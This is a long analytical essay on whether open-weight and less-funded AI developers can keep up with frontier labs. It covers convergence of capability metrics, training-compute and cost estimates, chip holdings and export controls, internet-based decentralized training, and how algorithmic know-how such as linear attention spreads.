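The same three researchers, with further colleagues, later qualified their conclusion. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that convergence depends on how one measures ability. Two models' scores will converge on a measure that can't go above 100%, but the same two models won't converge on many measures that have no upper limit.

They treat a measure as a function P(C), which gives the score that a model reaches with effective compute C. The function has to be smooth and must never fall as C rises. Suppose one developer's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year and another's by a factor of b, with b > a > 1. They call a measure meek if the difference between the two scores always dies away:

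P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀) → 0 as t → ∞, for every such a and b and every C₀ > 0

They call a measure mighty if it fails this test. Two theorems sort measures into the two classes.

The theorem for bounded measures is that if there is some M such that P(C) ≤ M for every C, then P is meek. Both developers' scores rise towards the same upper limit, so the gap between them shrinks towards zero.

The theorem for unbounded measures needs a technical condition, that the slope of P plotted against log log C eventually only rises or only falls. P is then meek if and only if

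P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

An unbounded measure therefore converges only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That double logarithm rises only from about 3.9 to 4.1 when compute increases ten-thousandfold, from 10^22 to 10^26 operations.

The double logarithm marks the boundary because it makes the gap between two quantities growing exponentially at different rates approach a constant. The logarithm of b^t·C₀ is t·log b + log C₀, and the ratio of this to the same expression for a approaches log b / log a as t grows. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a difference. In the worked case, a measure equal to log log C would leave a lasting gap of about 0.57.

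Common unbounded measures grow much faster than that. One is the logarithm of 1/error, which engineers call counting nines. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability adds one nine. When errors are rare, the error rate is roughly proportional to reducible loss, so this measure rises linearly with log C. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that with the 2022 exponent, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute.

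The table uses the ratio of the two losses as a proxy for the ratio of the two error rates. Between year 4 and year 20, the difference in loss falls from 0.20 to 0.012, but the fixed-budget developer goes from making twice as many errors as the frontier developer to making 29 times as many. The logarithm of the ratio is α·t·log g, so it grows by 0.17 every year without limit.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks if the chance of failure stays tolerable.

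In the worked case, suppose that each step of a task initially fails 1% of the time, that steps fail independently, and that the failure rate falls in proportion to reducible loss. The engineer who wants accuracy cares about the chance of finishing a ten-step task, while the one who wants longer tasks cares about the longest task the model has a 50% chance of finishing.

| Year | Ten-step success, fixed budget | Ten-step success, growing budget | Longest task, fixed budget | Longest task, growing budget |
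|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 90.4% | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| 4 | 95.9% | 97.9% | about 170 steps | about 330 steps |
| 10 | 98.9% | 99.8% | about 630 steps | about 3,430 steps |

Between the fourth year and the tenth, the frontier model's advantage in accuracy shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.9. At some point, it stops being worth a higher price to an engineer who mainly wants accuracy. But for an engineer who wants the model to complete longer tasks, the advantage grows over the same period from about 160 steps to 2,800.

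Real progress on long tasks has been much faster than these figures, which are not forecasts. In the worked case the frontier developer's longest task doubles about every 21 months, while the evaluation group METR measured a doubling every 131 days since 2023, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Pre-training loss is evidently a poor guide to how quickly task length grows. The contrast between the two engineers doesn't depend on the exact speed, though, because it arises from the fact that only one of the measures has a ceiling.

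Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a bigger computer is pointless for beating humans, but more compute can still help an engine beat other engines. Many commercial uses of AI are probably like playing against a human, in that the model only has to be good enough. Research and long software projects look more like playing against other engines, where further improvement is still useful.

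Even if scores converge, the frontier developer's rivals gain nothing when only rank matters. If a government awards a contract to the highest-scoring model, for example, the frontier developer wins it however small its lead.

It is also hard to tell from a few months of data whether a measure is bounded. Gaps on bounded measures widen before they narrow, so the large gap that opened on Amazon's very long tasks during 2026 could appear on either kind of measure. Testers tend to replace a benchmark once models have nearly solved it, so the gap on each benchmark may close while a gap remains on whichever one is current.

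### Where the premises are weak

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that models converge because they are all approaching the same fixed target, the distribution of human text. They were already unsure in 2025 whether this would hold with reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that human text doesn't contain. Their doubts matter more now that developers such as Moonshot AI put substantial compute into reinforcement learning. A developer with more money can create new training tasks as well as train its models better on the old ones, and its rivals may not be working towards the same target.

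A small difference in loss can also accompany a large difference in ability. Very few tokens on the web depend on correct arithmetic, so a model that can't add has only a slightly higher average loss. In competitive settings, an opponent can look for these weaknesses.

The rate of shared progress is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that algorithms get 2 to 6 times more efficient each year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter post that presents its author's own view, gives a best guess of about 10 times, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and attributes much of the gain to better data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares individual models directly and gets results from 2 to 400 times, but calls that method quite unreliable.

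Using either end of the 2-to-50 range in the worked case changes the size of the result more than its direction. The difference in loss peaks at 0.26 in the fifth year at 2 times a year, and at 0.08 in the second year at 50 times a year.

It matters more whether everyone gets the same gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small transformers, the design that underlies today's language models, and small LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Many smaller improvements, such as better ways of encoding a word's position, helped about equally at every scale they tested and didn't add up to much.

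They estimate that progress between 2012 and 2023 made small training runs less than 100 times more efficient, but made runs at the scale notable models had reached by 2023 about 3,360 times more efficient. If that is right, developers who stay small miss most of the benefit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the results to estimate that, from 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers who kept scaling up and about every 13 months for anyone who stayed at 10^18 operations. Even the slower rate came almost entirely from the switch to transformers.

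If the fixed-budget developer in the worked case gets only the 13-month doubling, the difference in loss eventually shrinks, but it peaks at 0.34 instead of 0.21 and is still 0.20 after ten years. The evidence for the slower rate is limited. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, while the extrapolation ran to 10^23. The experiments also didn't test better data or post-training. The result is worse for developers who keep training small models from scratch than for Moonshot AI, which trains large ones and should get most of the gains that come with scale.

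Some progress isn't shared, because frontier developers have largely stopped publishing their methods. Fogelson and colleagues reply that bounded measures still converge as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely, but that could take a very long time. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models and found that training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. This suggests that secrecy isn't the main reason the leaders stay ahead, but also that a rival without comparable compute would struggle to join them.

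The constant budget is the least realistic assumption for open-weight developers. In the worked example, the fixed-budget developer takes ten years to reach the level the frontier developer reached in 5.7 years. Its lag is then 4.3 years and still growing, even though the difference in loss is shrinking. Real open-weight models have stayed a few months behind closed ones. Their developers must therefore have increased their effective compute about as fast as closed developers have, whether by spending more or by learning from others' models and methods.

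A more realistic rival would always have the same fraction of the leader's effective compute. Suppose it has a tenth, and both developers' compute grows 12.6-fold a year, the frontier developer's rate in the worked case. The rival then reaches every level 11 months after the leader. The difference in loss shrinks towards zero, but the rival continues to make about 1.4 times as many errors, and the longest task it can handle remains about 30% shorter. To lag by only four months, it would need a little over 40% of the leader's effective compute. This is the forecast of a steady delay, and it holds only if open developers keep raising their budgets for as long as the closed ones do.

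The leaders can't keep tripling their spending forever either. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million to train. If a $100 million cost tripled every year for ten years, a training run would cost $5.9 trillion. If the leaders' spending comes to grow no faster than their rivals', the ratio of error rates stops rising but doesn't fall. Fogelson and colleagues also prove that a measure stays in the same class if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though convergence then takes longer.

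All of this assumes that a better model doesn't help its owner make the next one. Pilz and colleagues note in a footnote that a leading developer could use its models as automated researchers, so that its efficiency improves faster than anyone else's. By 2026 this had begun to some extent. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, though it said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, told Axios that there were indications AI progress would speed up in the coming years (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

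Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, asks whether such a feedback loop could sustain itself with no extra computing power or human staff. For that to happen, AI would have to take over more kinds of research task fast enough that the tasks left to humans don't hold up the rest. It would also have to do more work per unit of compute, because a fixed stock of processors would have to cover more and more tasks.

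Each requirement has a threshold of 1, above which the gains from one round of research are more than enough to sustain the next. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both requirements were met in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs across the published evidence. The available data therefore can't rule the loop in or out, though Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not a probability. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which could stop the loop even if both requirements are met.

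If AI sped up AI research in a self-sustaining loop, even a constant lag of four months would matter more and more. The lag could also grow, depending partly on who could use the best models for research. Open developers can use their own models, and can pay for access to closed ones as long as closed developers keep selling it. If a closed developer kept its strongest model for its own researchers, rivals would have to use weaker ones, and might fall further behind even if their budgets rose steadily.

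## The computing power a frontier model takes, and who has it

Whether open developers can afford to keep up depends largely on the size and cost of frontier training runs. Outsiders can estimate the size of the runs quite well for many open models, because the developers publish the two main inputs to the estimate, the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

### Estimating training compute

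A simple rule estimates training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP):

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process a token, the model multiplies once by each active parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The rule leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to each other, so it slightly underestimates the total.

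DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The rule of six operations per parameter used per token gives an estimate of 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If V3 used all its parameters for every token, the same training would take about 18 times as much arithmetic.

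Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of computation by dividing the number of operations by the number a processor performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. The table below uses the same method for Nvidia's H800, assuming the chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 25% of its theoretical speed. Both assumptions are near the middle of the ranges Denain and Wu use.

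The inputs for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 come from Bai and colleagues. Those for K2-Horizon, an unrelated model from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, come from *K2-Horizon* (2026). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the figures for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced in 2025. For Kimi K3, the table uses two assumed token counts, 15.5 trillion (the same as K2) and 50 trillion.

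| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Rent for the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon (largest version) | 23.6 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | $5 million |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | $7 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | $7 million |
| Kimi K3, lower assumption | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | $22 million |
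| Kimi K3, higher assumption | 104 billion | 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10^25 | $70 million |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 | $120 million |
| Any model at 10^26 | – | – | 1.0 × 10^26 | $220 million |

K3 would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, so its pre-training was almost certainly smaller than that.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how much computing they used to train their current models. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 floating-point operations was xAI's closed Grok-3, from February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Some of the estimates for closed models are very indirect. Epoch AI inferred its figure of 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the model's benchmark scores, so the figure can't be used to work out how much computing those scores required.

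The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If that pace continued after Grok-3, the largest run had reached about 10^27 operations by July 2026, when K3 came out. That would be 30 to 100 times as many as K3's pre-training used.

This is hard to reconcile with K3's lag of about three months at release, since even a four-month lag should in theory require a little over 40% of the leader's effective compute. One possible explanation is that closed developers have put much of their extra computing into experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers instead of ever larger pre-training runs. Moonshot AI also seems to get a lot of capability from its compute. It reports that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did, though closed developers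 have presumably improved too.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

In January 2025, newspapers reported that DeepSeek had trained a model that rivalled the best American ones for less than $6 million. The figure comes from a table in DeepSeek's report. Pre-training took 2.664 million processor-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million.

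These numbers are physically plausible, though *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted them. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the pre-training hours gives about 35% of an H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster, so it didn't need exceptional efficiency to finish in that time.

The saving was also smaller than the headlines suggested. DeepSeek's report compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out six months earlier and which Anthropic's Dario Amodei said cost "a few $10M's to train". V3 was therefore perhaps four to eight times cheaper on a like-for-like basis. The gap with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was larger. Llama took 30.84 million processor-hours to train and V3 took 2.788 million, but nearly all of that difference is because Llama is a dense model with 11 times as many active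 parameters.

DeepSeek says in its report that the $5.576 million covers only the official training run. The figure excludes salaries, earlier research, and the smaller experiments DeepSeek used to choose the design, the algorithms and the data. It also treats the processors as rented by the hour. Buying 2,048 AI chips, at tens of thousands of dollars each, would cost tens of millions. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the 5,000 hours of post-training don't include that model's own training.

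Denain and Wu estimated how much developers spend on computing for research and development, apart from final training runs. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026, and Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of training the models each had released. They already had a similar estimate for OpenAI.

| Developer | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
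|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

If V3's final run was a similar share of what DeepSeek spent on developing it, the computing cost $25 million to $58 million in total. The same multipliers give $100 million to $700 million for K3. These figures are rough because they are based on only three companies. More than a third of MiniMax's final-run spending may have gone on a single video model, and Z.ai's total leaves out hardware that it owns.

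A company that follows others should be able to skip some experiments, because it can see what worked. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

Reinforcement learning has become a much bigger part of training since V3, whose post-training took 0.2% of its processor-hours. Moonshot AI created 51.2 million sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which a model attempts tasks, while training and testing K3, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot also trained nine teacher models and then combined their abilities in one model. Counting operations understates the processor time this kind of training takes, because the model has to write out long attempts one token at a time, and the processors spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

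Data costs money too. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Anthropic has a data budget in the billions of dollars, and that China's data industry is far behind. Developers can generate data themselves, but this takes more computing power. About 10 trillion of the tokens prepared for the K2-Horizon models were synthetic. If a model with 30 billion active parameters generated them, using two operations per parameter per token, generating them took 6 × 10^23 operations, a quarter as many as training the largest K2-Horizon.

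### Who has the processors

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing power that five large American developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the H100, the Nvidia chip that most developers used in 2023 and 2024.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
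| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training. That half could have supplied all the processor-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 in a little over three hours.

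The difference has probably grown since. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Nobody outside the Chinese companies has good counts of their processors. The $216 million that Z.ai spent was about a twenty-third of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Even if Z.ai had increased its spending tenfold by 2026, it would have had about 4% of OpenAI's budget, though that budget also covers serving customers. When Lambert visited Moonshot AI, he shocked its researchers by joking that an average researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand H100-equivalents to use. He also wrote that Chinese laboratories had raised orders of magnitude less capital than American ones.

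A large stock of processors doesn't guarantee a better model. When K3 came out in July, Lambert ranked developers by their best public model and put Moonshot AI third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta was sixth, and Google DeepMind, with perhaps 1.6 million H100-equivalents, was seventh. The timing was unfavourable to Google, which was between major releases, but it clearly didn't trail a start-up for lack of computing power.

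The same is true of some American companies that publish weights. Amazon owns data centres that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, and Nvidia makes most of the processors that other companies are short of. A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to explain Ergo's lag of almost six months. Amazon may have started late, rented its processors to customers instead, or be worse at training models.

Smaller developers can rent computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five developers in the table together probably used less than half. A final training run the size of K3's would take between 5,000 and 16,000 H100s for three months, or about a thousandth of the world's stock of AI computing power at the time. Over the same period, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 50,000 H100s, and one of 10^27 would take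 half a million.

### Chip controls and paying customers

Chinese developers can't always rent or buy the chips they could afford. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI processors to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the rules. It does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but has slower connections to other chips. Slower connections matter in a large training run, because thousands of processors constantly exchange results and sit idle if the results arrive late. DeepSeek worked hard to hide the delay by having each chip calculate one thing while it sends another. The US government banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023 and has revised the rules several times since.

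DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us", and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, which quotes the remark, takes DeepSeek's V3 model as evidence that export controls can't completely stop a country from making near-frontier models. But V3 needed only 2,048 chips, and controls on chips should hurt more as training runs get larger. A company can collect 5,000 good processors from old stock, foreign data centres or smugglers much more easily than half a million.

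Lambert has heard that Chinese laboratories get meaningful amounts of training compute by skirting the controls, though he says outsiders can measure very little of this. Chinese chips are a legal alternative, but so far on a smaller scale. Epoch estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia built with Huawei's Ascend chips has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

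Serving customers also takes processors away from training. Lambert points out that Chinese laboratories have had fewer customers, and so could use a larger share of their computing for training. But OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training in 2025, so even a rival with no customers would only halve its disadvantage. Z.ai's twenty-threefold disadvantage already accounts for this, because it is measured in research computing alone.

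Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights lets other companies run K3 on their own machines, which reduces the load on Moonshot's. But part of the revenue then goes to those companies, and Moonshot needs revenue to rent processors for its next model.

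### Training over the internet

People without a data centre could perhaps pool their machines, but ordinary large-scale training requires extremely fast connections between them. Many machines hold copies of the model, and each works on different text. After every batch, they average their proposed changes to the weights so that the copies stay identical. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange of these changes would take about eight days for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Training V3 took about 235,000 exchanges, so Epoch calculates that the whole run would last 5,000 years.

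Low-communication training cuts the traffic between machines in two ways. Each machine trains alone for many batches before sending anything, and then sends only a compressed summary of how its weights have changed. In early experiments with this approach, called DiLoCo, machines could train alone for up to 500 batches with only a small loss in quality.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed run of this kind. Participants trained for 30 batches between exchanges. For most of the network, they divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This shrank a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Exchanges were also 30 times less frequent, so total traffic fell about 4,400-fold. Each machine saved the changes it hadn't sent and added them to later rounds,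 so small changes weren't lost.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join, including people who might cheat, so a validator program tested a sample of the contributions on small pieces of text to see whether they improved the model's predictions. It also checked whether each participant's changes helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, which exposed people who copied someone else's work. Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network, handled the coordination and rewards.

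The table compares the run with two earlier ones and with Llama 2, which Meta trained in a data centre. Lidin and colleagues ran the general knowledge test, on which random guessing scores 25.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (internet) | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
| Consilience, first run (internet) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
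| Covenant-72B (internet) | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 70B (data centre) | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B is a big step up from other models trained over the internet, and it matches Llama 2 with a little over half the compute. Some of that saving is probably due to training data, which had improved a lot since Llama 2, so the result doesn't show that training over the internet is as efficient as training in a data centre. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark called it a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Covenant-72B's training compute was a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's, between a twentieth and a sixty-fifth of K3's, and about a two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP.

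Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so volunteers with gaming computers couldn't take part. According to Clark, about 20 participants took part at a time, which makes at least 160 B200s. The South Korean A.X K2 project had a cluster of 512 B200s for about 70 days, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*.

One copy of a model can be split among many weaker machines, but the models trained this way have been much smaller. Unreliable machines are probably a lesser obstacle. Even in Meta's own data centre, the training of Llama 3.1 405B stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, as *Agora* (2026) points out, but Meta still finished it.

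BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans to train a larger successor to Covenant-72B over the internet, on the same network. A model with K2's design and training data would need about six times Covenant-72B's compute, which is ambitious but not absurd. In 2025 the blockchain company 0G demonstrated a training method at 107 billion parameters but did not produce a finished model like Covenant's.

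Epoch found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. At the end of 2025, the largest of these runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest closed runs. If both kinds of run kept growing at the same rates, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubts that enough machines would be available. Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project so far, used people's spare processors to simulate proteins. At its peak rate, it could have done 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is within the range for K3.

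That comparison overstates what volunteers could achieve, because low-communication training gets less efficient as more machines join. Epoch roughly extrapolates that 10,000 machines would need six times as much compute as a data centre for the same result. At that efficiency, a Folding@home-sized effort would produce a model closer to DeepSeek-V3. Bitcoin is a more encouraging precedent, because its payments to participants attracted about $30 billion worth of equipment. That sum would buy enough AI hardware for a frontier training run, but someone would have to fund the payments.

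Reinforcement learning is better suited to scattered machines. Each machine can attempt tasks on its own, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model, and send back only the attempts. INTELLECT-2 used attempts from more than 800 machines to further train an existing open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. A network like this still needs somebody else to pre-train and publish the model.

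### Whom the cost excludes

Individuals, ordinary university groups and volunteer networks can't afford the computing power to pre-train a frontier model, and they probably won't be able to for the rest of the decade.

Well-funded public institutes are in a better position. Renting the computing power for K2-Horizon's final run would have cost about $5 million, roughly the size of the French grant behind BLOOM in 2022. In the institute's own tests, K2-Horizon came first or second on most agentic and coding benchmarks against four open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. It was weaker in expert-level science, and the comparison did not include Kimi K3. An institute like this can afford a model far above the mid-sized range, but a run of 10^26 operations would cost about 40 times as much as K2-Horizon's.

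Moonshot AI has already paid for a model that came out about three months behind the public frontier. The next few increases in training scale will be harder for companies like it. At the same H800 rates, a final run of 10^27 operations would cost more than $2 billion, not including experiments. Newer chips will lower that cost if Chinese companies can get them. A start-up that loses its investors, or can't obtain tens of thousands of good processors in one place, could be priced out within a year or two, so Lambert's warning about funding trouble is important to the forecast.

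Alibaba has a large cloud business to pay for training, so its main constraint is the supply of chips. Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are short of neither money nor chips. Any of them could pay for a frontier-sized training run and publish the weights, if they knew how to make the model good enough and saw a reason to give it away.

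## The know-how a frontier model takes, and how it spreads

In July 2026 Moonshot AI was ahead of Google DeepMind despite having far less computing power, which suggests that it was getting more out of each processor. This takes several kinds of know-how, some much easier for outsiders to get than others.

| Kind of know-how | Example | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | How the layers of a model share information | Open developers publish most of theirs, and rivals can often work out a closed developer's main idea |
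| Data recipes | Which texts to train on, and in what proportions | Usually a description of the method, without the data |
| Engineering practice | Keeping thousands of processors busy | Some code, plus whatever staff take with them when they change jobs |
| Training environments | Practice tasks with automatic graders, for reinforcement learning | Some of the software, but few of the tasks |
| Feedback from users | Records of where a model failed in real work | Very little, because it stays with the company that serves the users |

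Moonshot AI published much of this know-how for Kimi K3. It released the weights, the code and much of the training infrastructure, but kept the datasets and described only how it collected them, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. The infrastructure includes AgentENV, the software that runs the isolated virtual computers on which K3 practised. Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reports that AgentENV has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use it for almost any purpose.

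Closed developers publish much less, but rivals can learn a good deal just from seeing that something works. OpenAI didn't explain how it trained o1, the first reasoning model, but several other companies had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether companies with little computing power can compete, compares this to the four-minute mile. It also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

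Know-how also spreads when researchers change jobs, but the richest companies probably gain at least as much from this as they lose. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

### How much know-how is worth

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of know-how from the effect of computing power. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimated each one's training compute from its parameters and training tokens. They compared this with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, after correcting for lucky guesses. Then they fitted this equation:

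ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here C is the training compute and y is the score, so the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The period term captures progress that every developer shared. The developer term captures whatever made one company's models better than others from the same period with the same compute. The remainder is whatever made a particular model better or worse than its developer's usual standard.

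The estimate for β was 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%. Dividing a developer's term by β shows how much compute its know-how was worth. Microsoft's term was 1.41, and 10^(1.41/0.79) is about 60, so a typical small developer would have needed about 60 times as much compute to get the same score. The largest difference between developers was 61-fold. DeepSeek's factor was only 2.3, despite its reputation for efficiency.

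Efficiency also varied a lot among models from the same developer. After allowing for who made each model and when, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A company that has made one very efficient model evidently can't count on making another.

At the frontier, however, compute mattered far more than know-how. The best score in the data rose from 30.2%, for Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 84.6%, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. More compute accounts for +2.9, shared progress for +0.7 and the difference between the two companies for +0.3. The remainder is −1.3, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards.

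The +2.9 is probably too high. It relies on an outside estimate that training GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 operations, several times more than Epoch AI's trend suggests for the largest run even in mid-2026. If the true figure was a tenth of that, compute would account for about 2.1, which is still most of the rise. Mertens and colleagues found the same overall pattern without such estimates.

Know-how made a much bigger difference among weaker models. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15% on the test had taken 10^23.1 operations to train. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did slightly better with 10^21.4. Shared progress and know-how particular to the company contributed about equally to this fiftyfold reduction. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining the rest, and 10^21.4 operations would cover only the retraining.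 Microsoft's Phi models also learned partly from text that larger models had written. Some of what the study counts as know-how is therefore compute that had already gone into a bigger model.

The study's estimates of know-how at OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that matter most here, are too uncertain to show whether either has any advantage, and the study leaves out reasoning models. Still, the results suggest that an open developer with far less compute will struggle to compete at the frontier through cleverness alone, but has much better prospects if it builds mid-sized models.

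### From Gated DeltaNet to Kimi K3

Kimi K3's attention mechanism shows how quickly a published algorithm can spread. Attention is the part of a model that relates tokens to each other. Standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long requires about four times as many comparisons.

Linear attention replaces the comparisons between tokens with a fixed-size memory, a grid of numbers that the model updates after each token. Doubling the length of a text then only doubles the work, but the memory can't hold everything, so the model has to learn what to discard.

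Gated DeltaNet, a design from late 2024 that grew largely out of academic research, combines forgetting with correction. Let W be the memory, k a key that marks what the current token is about, and v the value to store under that key. The model first shrinks the whole memory by a factor α. It then looks up what the memory returns for k, compares the result with v, and writes back a fraction β of the error:

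W_new = αW + β(v − αWk)kᵀ

A year later Zhang (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, presented Moonshot AI's refinement, Kimi Delta Attention. It gives each channel of the key its own forgetting rate. These rates make up the diagonal of a matrix D, which takes the place of α:

W_new = WD + β(v − WDk)kᵀ

If every rate is the same, this reduces to the older rule, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains. With separate rates, the model can keep some kinds of information for longer than others. After ten tokens, a channel with a rate of 0.99 holds 90% of what was in it, while one with a rate of 0.5 holds about 0.1%.

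Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, less than two years after Gated DeltaNet. Three-quarters of its attention layers use the new mechanism, and the rest use a form of standard attention that DeepSeek developed for its V2 model, according to genaiassembling. Moonshot AI also set a lower limit on the forgetting rates, which stops some intermediate numbers from growing so large that the processors have to use slower code.

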